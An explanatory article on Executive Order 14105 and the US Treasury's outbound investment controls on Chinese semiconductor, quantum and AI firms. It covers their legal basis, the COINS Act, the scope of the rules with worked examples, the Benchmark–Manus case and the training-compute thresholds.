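# Executive Order 14105: US controls on investment in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI

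## What the order does and the legal authority behind it

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14105 on 9 August 2023 to limit American investment in Chinese companies working on semiconductors, quantum technology and artificial intelligence. The order created the first US system for screening outbound investment, which means investment by Americans or American firms in businesses abroad. The Treasury Department runs that system as the Outbound Investment Security Program, under regulations that it published in November 2024 and that took effect on 2 January 2025. The regulations forbid some deals and require investors to report others. In December 2025 Congress gave the program its own statute, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), and in October 2026 Treasury proposed wider rules under it.

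The concern extends beyond money to what Biden (2023), in *Executive Order 14105*, called the "intangible benefits" that often come with American investment: standing, help with management, contacts with other investors and skilled people, access to markets, and easier access to further finance. A Chinese chip start-up may well be able to raise money at home, but it will find it harder to replace the backing of a famous Californian venture fund, a partner from that fund on its board, and the introductions that follow. The emphasis on these benefits makes sense given how small the American share of the money is. *President Biden Issues Executive Order Restricting Outbound Investment in National Security Technologies* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, puts it at five percent of all foreign investment in China in 2021 and 2022.

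Neither export controls nor the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) covers such deals. Export controls restrict listed goods and technology from leaving the country, and CFIUS reviews foreign investment coming in. An American fund that buys a fifth of a Shanghai chip designer ships nothing abroad and sells no American company, so neither applies. Yet the deal can weaken the export controls. Treasury explained in a fact sheet, quoted in the *American Journal of International Law* note, that the United States already restricts exports of many of the same technologies and that American investment could help China learn to make them itself. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told the Associated Press that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can" (Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury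 proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*).

Opponents answer that sanctions and export controls can deal with the risk. The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service (2024) records both this argument and the case for new measures. The opponents have a point about sanctions. In November 2020 President Donald Trump barred Americans from trading the public securities of firms on a list of "Communist Chinese military companies", and Biden expanded the list in 2021. But the list covers only the companies it names, and a new start-up is unlikely to be on it. Biden's order applies according to what a company does, whether or not any official has heard of it.

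*Executive Order Restricts U.S. Outbound Investment into Sensitive Technology Sectors in China* (2024), an unsigned comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, points out that the outbound system has no advance clearance and no individual review. Investors must work out for themselves whether a deal is forbidden, reportable or unrestricted, and they carry the risk of getting it wrong. People in Washington called the idea "reverse CFIUS" before Biden signed the order, but the nickname is misleading because CFIUS reviews selected deals one at a time, which takes a great deal of staff work.

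### What Biden ordered

The order begins with Biden's finding that the governments of "countries of concern" pursue long-term strategies to advance technologies that matter for military, intelligence, surveillance and cyber purposes. He also found that they remove the barriers between civilian and defense industry so that their militaries can use commercial research. He gave better weapons and code-breaking as examples of what could result. The Annex names only one country of concern, the People's Republic of China, including Hong Kong and Macau. A later president could add a country by changing only the Annex.

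He then told the Treasury Secretary to write regulations covering two types of deals. Investors may make "notifiable transactions" but must report them. These involve technologies that in the Secretary's judgment "may contribute to the threat" to national security. Investors may not make "prohibited transactions", which involve technologies that pose a "particularly acute" threat because they could "significantly advance" the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern.

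Almost any advanced chip could meet the first test, since "may contribute" requires only a possibility. The second requires a degree of harm, though Biden set no numerical threshold. Both tests apply to the technology rather than the individual deal, so the result is the same whether an investor buys two percent of a company or all of it. They cover only three sectors: semiconductors and microelectronics, quantum information technologies, and artificial intelligence. Treasury could narrow the coverage further by end use, for example by including a product only if its purpose is military.

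The order gives Treasury strong enforcement powers, including the power to investigate, issue subpoenas, and refer suspected crimes to the Attorney General. Treasury may also "nullify, void, or otherwise compel the divestment of" a prohibited transaction, so an investor who closes a prohibited deal can lose it as well as pay a penalty. The order bans evasion and conspiracy, and lets Treasury extend the rules to Americans who knowingly direct a foreign company's prohibited deal and to foreign companies that Americans control. After consulting other agencies as appropriate, the Treasury Secretary may exempt any transaction that he or she finds to be "in the national interest of the United States". The order sets no criteria for that finding.

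The order is addressed to the Treasury Secretary, and it did not bind investors until Treasury's regulations took effect, nearly seventeen months after the signing in August 2023. The power to unwind deals covers only those made after the regulations took effect. The *American Journal of International Law* note reports that even before the signing, several US investment firms had announced that they were pausing or cutting back certain transactions, or splitting off their Chinese operations.

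Biden gave the Secretary until 2 January 2026, one year after the regulations took effect, to assess whether to amend them, including whether to add or drop technologies within the three sectors. The Secretary also had to report to the president within that year, and annually after that, on how well the measures worked, and recommend larger changes where appropriate, such as adding sectors or countries. Congress enacted its own list of technologies and countries fifteen days before the first deadline.

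### The argument from emergency powers

Biden based the order chiefly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. The order's wording closely follows the statute.

Section 1701 of title 50 of the US Code first requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to US national security, foreign policy or the economy. Biden found one in China's progress in sensitive technologies. Of the four requirements, the order fits this one least well, because Biden himself called China's strategy "comprehensive, long-term", which is hard to reconcile with an unusual threat. Past practice gives him some support. The *Harvard Law Review* comment observes that presidents have long applied IEEPA to situations that look quite ordinary, and that Congress has historically raised little objection.

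The threat must also have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". American investment starts inside the United States, so a president who declared the investment itself to be the emergency would have had trouble meeting this requirement. Biden avoided the problem by identifying China's technological advance as the threat and saying only that American investments "risk exacerbating" it.

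Third, the president must formally declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which Biden did in the order's next sentence.

Once an emergency exists, section 1702 lets the president "investigate", "regulate", "prohibit" or otherwise control the acquisition of property, and other dealings in it, if a foreign country or one of its nationals has "any interest" in that property. An American who buys new shares from a Chinese company is acquiring property in which a Chinese national has an interest, so the section covers a ban on the purchase. The wording applies a little less clearly when an American firm builds a new plant in China with its own money and the only Chinese party is the subsidiary it sets up there. But "any interest" is a broad phrase, and the Supreme Court read it broadly in *Regan v. Wald* (1984), a case about controls on travel spending.

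IEEPA covers transactions in property in which there is a foreign interest, and the president's power under it extends, as the law firm HSF Kramer summarizes it, to any person subject to US jurisdiction. Some may object that the program restricts Americans, such as a fund in California investing its clients' money, while IEEPA is associated with freezing foreign bank accounts. That objection is weak as a reading of the statute, and sanctions have always worked largely by barring Americans from dealing with particular parties.

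The emergency's duration raises a harder question, because an emergency that rests on another country's long-term strategy has no natural end. By law a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, so this one has needed a new notice every August, under Biden in 2024 and under Trump in 2025 and 2026. The president can renew it with a signature, but Congress needs a joint resolution that becomes law to end it, which in practice means a majority large enough to override a veto. Dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still running, including the first, which dates from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago. This is a fair complaint about the 1977 statute, but it gives a challenger little basis for attacking this order in particular, because every other IEEPA program has the same defect.

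Members of Congress had debated outbound screening since 2017 without enacting it, and on the day of the signing two House Republicans, Patrick McHenry and Blaine Luetkemeyer, called for policy "through legislation, rather than executive fiat". The *Harvard Law Review* comment argues that Congress cannot agree on a China policy and events abroad will not wait for it, so emergency powers are necessary while the gridlock lasts. This argument is about the power's usefulness and does not show that Congress granted it in 1977. It is also open to the objection, which the law professor Josh Blackman has made about gridlock in general, that the status quo stays when Congress reaches no consensus.

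Biden's defenders can make a better argument from the report accompanying the 2023 appropriations act. In it, Congress "encouraged" the Commerce and Treasury Departments to consider setting up a program on outbound investment and asked what resources they would need. This did not grant any legal power, but it makes it hard to claim that Congress had considered and rejected the idea.

### Testing the argument against the tariff ruling

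On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and had imposed duties on goods from almost every trading partner. His lawyers argued that two words in section 1702, "regulate" and "importation", gave him the power to do so.

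Although the president lost a major IEEPA case over tariffs, the majority's reasoning favors other IEEPA programs. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, concluded that each of the statute's nine verbs authorizes a distinct action in "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". Prohibiting transactions was one of his two examples. He wrote that none of the verbs covers raising revenue. Tariffs belong to the taxing power, which the Constitution gives to Congress, and Congress has delegated parts of that power only explicitly and within strict limits.

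A ban on buying a stake in a Chinese chip company raises no revenue, and the statute expressly includes the verb "prohibit". The duty to report a deal fits fairly easily under "investigate" or "regulate". The phrase about "controlling domestic actors" largely answers the complaint that the program restrains Americans. However, the Court did not rule on investment. The case concerned imports, and the Court declined to define the outer limits even of the power to regulate those. Still, both sides took the power to prohibit for granted. The government argued that a tariff is milder than a ban, so a statute that permits the ban must permit the tariff. Roberts answered that a tariff is a different kind of measure, but he did not question the power to impose a ban.

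A challenger would find the most promising material in a part of Roberts's opinion that only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined. There he applied the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to show clear authorization from Congress before it uses a power of extraordinary economic and political significance. He refused to exempt emergency statutes, and he counted it against the tariffs that no president had used IEEPA to impose them in half a century. A challenger could make the same argument about the order, since the first outbound screening program came forty-six years after IEEPA and the *American Journal of International Law* note calls the order's scope "unprecedented".

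The comparison with the tariffs is weak. Presidents have regularly used IEEPA to forbid transactions, and Trump's 2020 ban on trading Chinese military companies' securities closely resembles Biden's program. The two measures also differ in scale. The government cited projections that the tariffs would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion, while the order covers parts of three industries in one country.

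The votes in the tariff case also make it hard to find five justices who would strike down a ban on investments. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026), Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result but saw no need for the major questions doctrine. Jackson also drew on the legislative history and concluded that Congress had meant to delegate a power "to freeze and control foreign property transactions", which comes close to describing the outbound program. The three dissenters, Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, would have upheld even the tariffs.

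The ruling did undercut one argument for the order's legality. Two years earlier, the *Harvard Law Review* comment had cited *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) as evidence that judges read IEEPA broadly and defer to the president. In that case, the Court upheld the suspension of Americans' legal claims against Iran. Roberts called the case "exceedingly narrow" and gave it no weight. Defenders of the order would now do better to argue from the word "prohibit" than from a tradition of deference. The weakest step in Biden's argument, that the threat is "unusual and extraordinary", remains untested. The justices decided the case on the meaning of the verbs in section 1702, so they did not need to rule on whether the threats Trump named met that standard, or on whether courts may review the question.

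### What the COINS Act changed

Congress had already given the controls a second legal basis before that ruling. Trump signed the COINS Act on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defense bill. Its provisions on outbound investment form a new Title VIII of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which also contains the authority for CFIUS to review inbound deals.

Title VIII gives the power to the Treasury Secretary directly and does not make it depend on an emergency. The Secretary "may prohibit" Americans from knowingly making covered investments in listed technologies, according to Counsel Stack's *Prohibition on investments*, an online copy of the law. This power is discretionary, and like Biden's order, the Act stops no deals until regulations put the bans into effect. Congress set a deadline of 13 March 2027 for the regulations. It also added requirements that were not in Biden's order.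 HSF Kramer lists annual reports and annual testimony to Congress, a public database of the foreign companies involved, and a duty to tell Congress when the government exempts a deal from the prohibition.

A separate sanctions clause in the Act lets the president use IEEPA powers to stop Americans from investing in, or buying significant amounts of the shares or debt of, Chinese companies that knowingly run significant operations in defense or surveillance technology. The law firm Latham & Watkins stresses that Congress authorized these sanctions but did not require them. The sanctions could cover stock-market purchases, which the investment program generally exempts. Congress did not specify whether a president must declare an emergency before using the clause, and lawyers could argue either position. The clause refers to IEEPA's powers as a whole, but it cites only sections 1702 and 1704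 for carrying out the sanctions and omits section 1701, which contains the emergency requirement.

For now the program still rests on the national emergency Biden declared. Treasury issued the 2024 rule under the order and IEEPA, and after the Act passed it told investors to keep complying with the rule in full. Congress acknowledged the existing regulations in a clause telling Treasury to "amend, terminate, supersede, revoke, or streamline" them as necessary, which Covington's *FY26 NDAA Outbound Investment Provisions Overview* (2025) quotes. The clause doesn't enact the 2024 rule into law, but it is now harder to argue that Biden acted against the will of Congress, because Congress kept his program and built on it.

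The U.S. Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), proposed in October 2026, would base the program's new rules on Title VIII and continue to apply the old rules to conduct that took place while they were in force. Treasury is taking comments until 7 December 2026. If it meets its March 2027 deadline, the new rules will be final before the emergency next comes up for renewal in August 2027. If the emergency lapsed after that, the lapse would matter mainly for cases about older deals.

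The COINS Act, however, expires seven years after its enactment, on 18 December 2032, while the emergency has no end date. HSF Kramer notes that Congress will then have to take up the question again. If Congress fails to agree, as it did for years before 2025, a president who wants to keep the controls could use IEEPA again, because Congress specified in Title VIII that nothing in it limits the president's other powers.

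## Which investors and deals the Treasury rules cover

Treasury wrote the regulations in three rounds (US Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024)). On 9 August 2023, the day Biden signed the order, it issued an advance notice outlining the main concepts. It received 60 comment letters, many from business associations, which mostly asked for clearer definitions, a better fit with other US controls, and a narrow program that would do little damage to American competitiveness. Treasury issued a full draft on 21 June 2024, received over 40 more letters, and released the final regulations, the 2024 rule, on 28 October. The draft had exempted payments under binding commitments that investors made before the order, and the 2024 rule moved that cutoff to 2 January 2025.

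The 2024 rule still applies while Treasury works on the October 2026 proposal, which it must finalize by 13 March 2027. The new rules will not be retroactive, according to Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), so an investor closing a deal this winter needs to apply the test in the 2024 rule.

### The investor and the type of deal

The rule applies to "US persons", a term that covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, entities organized under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. An American living in Shanghai is a US person, and so is a French investor who signs a deal while visiting New York.

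A foreign subsidiary is not a US person, but its American parent must report the subsidiary's notifiable deals and take all reasonable steps to prevent prohibited ones. These duties apply if the parent holds more than half of the subsidiary's votes or of the voting power on its board. For funds, they also apply to an American general partner or investment adviser. Many venture funds are run from California but registered in the Cayman Islands, which does not exempt them.

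Most covered deals make the investor an owner. The rule covers share purchases with no minimum percentage. It also covers rights to acquire shares later, such as convertible notes, and the later conversion is a separate deal that the investor has to check again. Ordinary bank loans are not covered, but loans that give the lender a share of profits or a seat on the board are. The rule also applies when a US company builds a facility in China for a listed activity, even if it buys nothing from anyone Chinese, or enters a joint venture with a Chinese partner for such work, wherever the venture is located.

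Stakes in foreign funds are harder to classify because the investor doesn't choose the companies. For example, a US pension plan that becomes a limited partner (a passive investor) in a Hong Kong fund makes a covered deal if it knows at the time that the fund will likely invest in Chinese companies in the three sectors, and if the fund then makes a deal that would be covered if a US investor made it.

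### The target

The target must be a "covered foreign person". This usually means it has a sufficient tie to China and engages in one of the listed chip, quantum or AI activities. A company has that tie if it is incorporated, headquartered or has its principal place of business in China. The 2024 rule defines the principal place of business as the place from which managers run the company. Chinese government bodies also have the tie, as do Chinese citizens and permanent residents who are neither US citizens nor green-card holders.

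A company outside China also has the tie if such people and entities together hold at least 50 percent of its equity, its votes or its board's voting power. The holders need not act together, so a Singapore company would have the tie if three unrelated Chinese funds each held 17 percent. The rules also do not multiply percentages down a chain of companies. If Chinese holders own 60 percent of a Singapore parent, and the parent owns 60 percent of a Malaysian subsidiary, the subsidiary has the tie too, even though the Chinese holders' indirect share of it is only 36 percent.

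The financial-dependence test can make a company a covered foreign person even if it has no Chinese owners. The company must hold shares, a board seat or contractual power over management in a Chinese firm doing work listed in the rules, and more than half of its revenue, net income, capital spending or operating expenses must be attributable to such firms. Without this test, an investor could avoid the rules by buying into a Dutch holding company whose only real business was a chip designer in Shenzhen.

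### What the investor knew

The investor's duties depend on what it knew when it made the deal. Knowledge includes both actual knowledge and awareness that something is highly probable. The rule also treats an investor as knowing whatever a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" would have turned up. Treasury looks at the questions the investor asked, the contractual assurances it got or tried to get, its use of public and commercial databases, and its response to warning signs. It also looks for signs that the investor deliberately avoided finding out.

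This standard is fairer than strict liability, since a start-up can lie to its investors. But it also means that much of the program's cost goes to lawyers and due diligence, even for deals that turn out to be unrestricted. The investor has to establish who owns a private company, where its managers work and sometimes how much computing power it used to train a model. A founder may not want to share this with an outsider.

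### Exceptions

The broadest exception covers securities traded publicly on any exchange in the world. An American may buy shares of a listed Chinese chip maker as long as the purchase brings no rights beyond the standard protections of a minority shareholder. Treasury at first held that a right to nominate directors went beyond those protections. Shareholders get this right with as little as 1 percent of a company in mainland China or Taiwan and 2.5 percent in Hong Kong, so an ordinary purchase on the exchange could lose the exception. In December 2025 Treasury reversed its position for nomination rights that similarly situated shareholders generally have. A right to appoint a director still takes a purchase out of the exception. McDermott Will & Schulte's *New guidance on OISP's publicly traded securities exception and the COINS Act* (2026) describes this change and reports that an American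 may now also sign up for shares in an initial public offering before the listing, provided that the shares are trading by the time the American acquires them.

Limited partners are exempt if they commit no more than $2 million to the fund, according to Reed Smith's *Outbound investment rules expanded*. They are also exempt if they have a "binding contractual assurance" that the fund will not use their money for a restricted deal, in the words of the rule quoted in Mondaq's *US Law Will Widen Constraints on Outbound Investments*. A large American institution can therefore invest $200 million in an Asian fund that also backs Chinese AI companies, if the fund keeps the institution's money out of those deals. The fund still gains whatever prestige comes with the American name, one of the benefits Biden's order was meant to deny.

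Transfers within a corporate group are exempt when they support work outside the listed activities, or listed work that the subsidiary was doing before 2 January 2025. An American company can keep paying its engineers in Shanghai, but it can't use the exception to start new listed work there. A buyout of all the Chinese-held interests in a company is also exempt, so long as the company is not a covered foreign person afterward.

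### Americans who direct foreign deals

The Treasury rule also bars US persons from "knowingly directing" a foreign entity's deal that would be prohibited for a US person. Otherwise, an American partner at a London fund could avoid the rule by having the fund invest. The ban applies to people who have the authority to make or substantially take part in the entity's decisions, such as officers, directors and senior fund managers, and who use it to order or approve the deal.

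The partner can comply by recusal, which means staying out of the negotiations, the deal documents and the vote, and making no recommendation. The London fund may then go ahead, so the Chinese company gets the money but not the American partner's judgment and contacts.

### Notice and penalties

An investor in a notifiable deal must file a report through Treasury's online portal within 30 days after closing. The report describes the investor, the deal, the target and its technology. Filing a report does not make a prohibited deal lawful. An investor who learns only after closing that a deal was covered must report it within 30 days of finding out.

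The penalties come from IEEPA. The maximum civil penalty is $377,700 (as adjusted by Treasury for inflation in January 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a venture fund, twice the transaction value is usually the larger amount. A fund that made a prohibited investment of $30 million could be fined $60 million and also forced to sell its stake. A willful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Treasury takes into account whether an investor comes forward voluntarily.

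### A worked example

Suppose a venture fund in California pays $20 million for 10 percent of an AI start-up. Three engineers founded the company in Beijing and later moved it to Singapore, where it is now incorporated. The fund is a US person and is buying new shares in a private company, so the type of deal is covered. The exception for listed securities does not apply, nor does the $2 million limit, which is only for stakes in funds.

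The result now depends on the start-up's tie to China. If the founders live in Singapore and manage the company from there, its headquarters and principal place of business are outside China, but the founders are still Chinese citizens. If they own 45 percent of the company and two Chinese funds own another 15 percent, their combined share is 60 percent before the deal and 54 percent after the new shares dilute it, so the company has the tie in both cases.

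If the founders and the Chinese funds together hold only 40 percent, their ownership does not make the company a covered foreign person, but the California fund still has to check the company's accounts. Suppose most of the engineers stayed in a Beijing subsidiary that builds the AI system, and that subsidiary accounts for $12 million of the group's $20 million in yearly operating expenses. That is 60 percent, so the Singapore parent is a covered foreign person through financial dependence, and would remain one unless the company moved the work out of China as well as its registration.

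If the start-up meets either test, the purpose of its AI system and the computing power used to train it determine whether the fund must abandon the deal, report it, or do neither. Before signing, the fund should collect the list of shareholders, their citizenship, the accounts for each subsidiary and the training records, and have the start-up guarantee in the contract that they are accurate. If the fund doesn't ask for this information, it can't later defend itself by saying it didn't know.

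### Benchmark and Manus

In spring 2025, within months of the rule taking effect, the Californian venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the start-up Butterfly Effect. The company had offices in Beijing and Wuhan when, in March 2025, it launched Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. The news site Semafor reported in May that Treasury was examining the deal. According to Semafor, Benchmark's lawyers had cleared it partly because Butterfly Effect built Manus on other companies' AI models and did not develop its own.

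Manus's move to Singapore could not have cleared Benchmark, because the rule looks at the target at the time of the deal. Manus laid off staff in China and became a Singapore company in the summer of 2025, after Benchmark had invested and after Semafor had reported Treasury's review. Commentary on the case still tends to focus on the move. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), from a research firm that follows China's economy, describes Treasury as having struggled to justify its review after Manus changed its legal home, which the dates make doubtful. Benchmark had a better defense in the argument about the models, because a company that only builds on other firms' AI may not be "developing" an AI system in the rule's sense. The move helped later American investors more, and China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened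 Investment Rules* (2026) describes it as a way around the US restrictions.

Treasury has not announced a finding or a penalty. Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought Manus for about $2 billion in December 2025. China's commerce ministry began reviewing the sale in January 2026, and on 27 April the country's economic planning agency ordered the parties to undo it. By early June, investors including Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG, formerly the Chinese arm of Sequoia Capital, were planning to buy the company back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). Manus told users in August that it was returning to independence. In October it raised more than $500 million in a round led by the Asian investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s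 Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026).

The later rounds are some evidence that a successful Chinese-founded start-up can replace American money, at least once it is famous. They are weaker evidence that young companies can do the same, because Manus had Benchmark's backing when it needed money. In June, Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. If it does, new American investors will no longer be able to argue that it isn't Chinese.

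### What the 2026 proposal would change

The 2026 proposal would add Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to China as countries of concern. Accounts of the COINS Act from early 2026 also list Venezuela, but Congress included it only while it was under the regime of Nicolás Maduro, as Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) notes. Treasury left Venezuela off its list because Maduro has since lost power, Shalal (2026) reported in *US Treasury drops Venezuela from countries facing outbound US investment restrictions*. The additions will probably affect few deals, because sanctions already block most American investment in the four countries.

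The new tests for which target companies are covered matter more. The proposal would extend the rule to any company under the "control or direction" of a Chinese person or body. Rhodium Group explains this as the power to steer the company through voting shares, a contract or any other means. In the worked example, founders with a minority of the shares could bring the Singapore company under the rule by controlling it. Treasury would also broaden "principal place of business" to include the place where a company mainly does its business, even if its official headquarters are elsewhere. This would cover a start-up that sends its chief executive to Singapore but leaves its laboratory in Beijing. Rhodium Group also expects the broader definition to cover many Chinese biotechnology firms registered in the Cayman Islands.

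These changes close a gap, but they require investors to make a judgment instead of a calculation. An investor can add up shareholdings to see whether they reach 50 percent, but competent lawyers could disagree about whether a founder with 20 percent of the shares "directs" a company. The penalties for a wrong answer are severe.

The proposal would also require Americans at foreign companies to personally notify Treasury of any notifiable deal they knowingly direct. The 2024 rule only requires them to stay out of deals that would be prohibited for an American. Under the proposal, an American executive at a Dutch manufacturer that buys a Chinese maker of ordinary chips would have to report the purchase even if it had no other connection to the United States. Some foreign employers may respond by keeping Americans away from their China business. Congress did narrow the duty in one respect.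 Sidley's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2025 Updates* (2026) notes that under the Act the duty no longer applies to a foreign entity's limited-partner stakes in non-US funds.

The 2024 rule prohibits an otherwise notifiable deal when the target is on certain government lists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List of firms that face export restrictions. Treasury has proposed prohibiting more deals by adding the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list, and a forthcoming list of biotechnology companies of concern. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments in China* (2026) counts this among the proposal's main changes. Rhodium Group reads the proposal as also covering targets whose affiliates or subsidiaries are listed, so investors would have to check the whole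 corporate group.

Small investors may get some relief. Wiseman and Tang reported that the new rules would apply only to investments of more than $50,000, whereas the 2024 rule has no general minimum. They did not distinguish between prohibited and notifiable deals, and other reports differ on whether the minimum covers both, so an angel investor who put $40,000 into a prohibited business might still break the rules. The $2 million limit for fund stakes could also change, because Congress left the new amount to Treasury.

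Congress also told Treasury to set up a process for giving investors confidential, non-binding feedback on whether a planned deal is prohibited. The 2024 rule has no such process, and the vaguer tests for control and location will increase the need for one.

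## Which chip, quantum and AI activities are covered

Once an investor has established that a target company is tied to China, the company's activities determine whether the deal is forbidden, reportable or unrestricted. The US Treasury Department's 2024 rule lists the activities that make a deal forbidden or reportable. Most entries begin with a verb such as "designs", "fabricates" or "develops", so a Chinese firm that only buys advanced chips, or uses an AI model that another company built, generally falls outside both lists.

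### Semiconductors

Treasury covered most of China's chip industry, and split it between the tiers by stage of production.

| Activity | Prohibited | Notifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Any software for designing chips or advanced packaging | None |
| Manufacturing equipment | Machines for making chips on the wafer in volume, or for advanced packaging in volume; anything designed exclusively for extreme ultraviolet lithography | None |
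| Chip design | Chips at or above the performance level in US export controls; chips designed to run at 4.5 kelvin or colder | All other chips |
| Chip fabrication | Logic chips with non-planar transistors or at 16/14 nanometers or less; NAND flash memory with 128 layers or more; DRAM memory at 18 nanometers half-pitch or less; chips made from gallium compounds, graphene transistors or carbon nanotubes; chips for 4.5 kelvin or colder | All other chips |
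| Packaging | Advanced packaging, which stacks chips or joins them closely side by side | All other packaging |
| Supercomputers | Machines with 100 petaflops in double precision, or 200 in single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet | None |

The bans on investment in chip design software and chipmaking machines have no performance threshold. An American may not invest in a Chinese company that makes machines for volume chip fabrication, even if the machines can only produce simple chips like those in washing machines. This strictness makes sense because Chinese chip makers depend heavily on foreign suppliers for both the software and the machines, and domestic substitutes would weaken US export controls.

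For chip design, Treasury used the performance threshold from the Commerce Department's export category for advanced AI chips. When Treasury finalized the rule, a chip met that threshold with a score of at least 4,800, or a lower score if its computing power was high relative to its size. The score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 4,992.

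The rule for fabrication depends on the manufacturing process instead, where a smaller number of nanometers means a newer generation. A chip's designer and its manufacturer can therefore be treated differently. Suppose a Shanghai company designs a phone processor that is far too slow to count as an AI chip, and a Chinese factory makes it on a 7-nanometer process. An American fund may invest in the designer if it reports the deal, but it may not invest in the factory.

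An AI cluster that is modest by 2026 standards can reach the supercomputer limit. About 3,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips reach 100 petaflops in theory, and they fit easily in the space the rule specifies, roughly a room 65 feet square and 10 feet high. The ban also covers companies that install or sell such machines, so an investor in a Chinese data center builder has to check the limit too.

### Quantum technology

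Quantum technology has no notifiable tier. Treasury prohibited investment in any company that develops a quantum computer of any size or power, or that produces critical components for one. Its examples of components are dilution refrigerators and two-stage pulse tube cryocoolers, which are both cooling equipment. Many quantum computers work only at a tiny fraction of a degree above absolute zero, so a country that cannot buy or make such equipment will struggle to build those computers.

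Treasury also prohibited investment in quantum sensors for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use. It likewise prohibited investment in quantum networks intended for those uses, for linking quantum computers or for secure communications. The rule does not cover a company that makes quantum sensors only for hospital scanners.

Quantum technology has a single tier because most of the activities Treasury chose fit Biden's test of a "particularly acute" threat, leaving little for a milder category. A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use, and the definitions of the listed sensors and networks mostly specify a sensitive use. Quantum computers fit the test less well when they are small laboratory machines with a few unreliable qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits, which cannot break encryption. Treasury could have required notice of investments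 in such machines, but an investor who backs one is usually funding an attempt to build a larger one.

### Artificial intelligence: purpose and computing power

The 2024 rule defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Such a system takes in data, turns them into a model through automated or statistical analysis, and uses the model to reach a result. The definition also includes any software, hardware or tool that runs even partly on such a system. It covers spam filters as well as chatbots, so Treasury limited the controls by purpose and by the computing power used in training.

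A deal is prohibited if the target develops an AI system designed exclusively for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or intends its system for one of these uses. Treasury's military examples include target identification, combat simulation, weapons design and logistics. Its surveillance examples include image recognition and location tracking, but a phone maker that offers these features to ordinary customers does not trigger the ban unless it also intends them for government intelligence or mass surveillance.

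Investors need only give notice when the system is designed for one of these uses as well as others, but the company does not intend it for any of them. This covers few cases, because companies rarely design a product for a use they don't intend. Investors must also give notice when the company intends the system for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing (authorized attacks to find weaknesses in a computer network) or the control of robots.

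The word "develops" covers every stage before serial production, including design and "substantive modification". A company that builds a product on another firm's model develops an AI system only if it does such work on the underlying model. Benchmark's defense of its investment in Manus rests on this definition. Treasury also made an allowance for companies that customize another firm's model strictly for internal, non-commercial use, so adapting a model to sort its own paperwork does not put a Chinese bank off limits to American investors. The allowance excludes military, intelligence and surveillance uses, as well as forensics, penetration testing and robot control.

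Computing power is a separate test, which applies whatever the system is for. Treasury set these lines by the number of computational operations used in training:

- More than 10^25 operations: prohibited.
- More than 10^24 operations, using mainly biological sequence data such as DNA or proteins: prohibited.
- More than 10^23 operations: notifiable, if no ban applies.

Treasury's June 2024 draft proposed alternative thresholds for the two bans. The general threshold it chose, 10^25 operations, matches the one at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. It is a tenth of the 10^26 operations above which Biden in 2023 ordered American developers to report on their models. A lower threshold for biology is reasonable because biological models are usually much smaller than language models. EvolutionaryScale, an American company, used about 1.07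 × 10^24 operations to train ESM3, one of the largest protein models of 2024, so the biology threshold is close to the amount of computation used for the field's leading models. Treasury committed to reviewing all three thresholds periodically.

### Working out the compute

Investors can estimate training compute from two figures that developers often publish:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

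Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Some models use only part of their network for each token, so the calculation includes only the parameters in that part.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

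6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is 33 times the notice threshold but only a third of the general ban threshold. Based on compute alone, an American could have invested in DeepSeek but would have had to report the deal. The estimate is plausible given the hardware use DeepSeek reported, which was about 2.8 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s. Each H800 can perform roughly 10^15 16-bit operations per second. At full speed they would have performed about 10^25 operations, but training runs usually achieve well under half of full speed.

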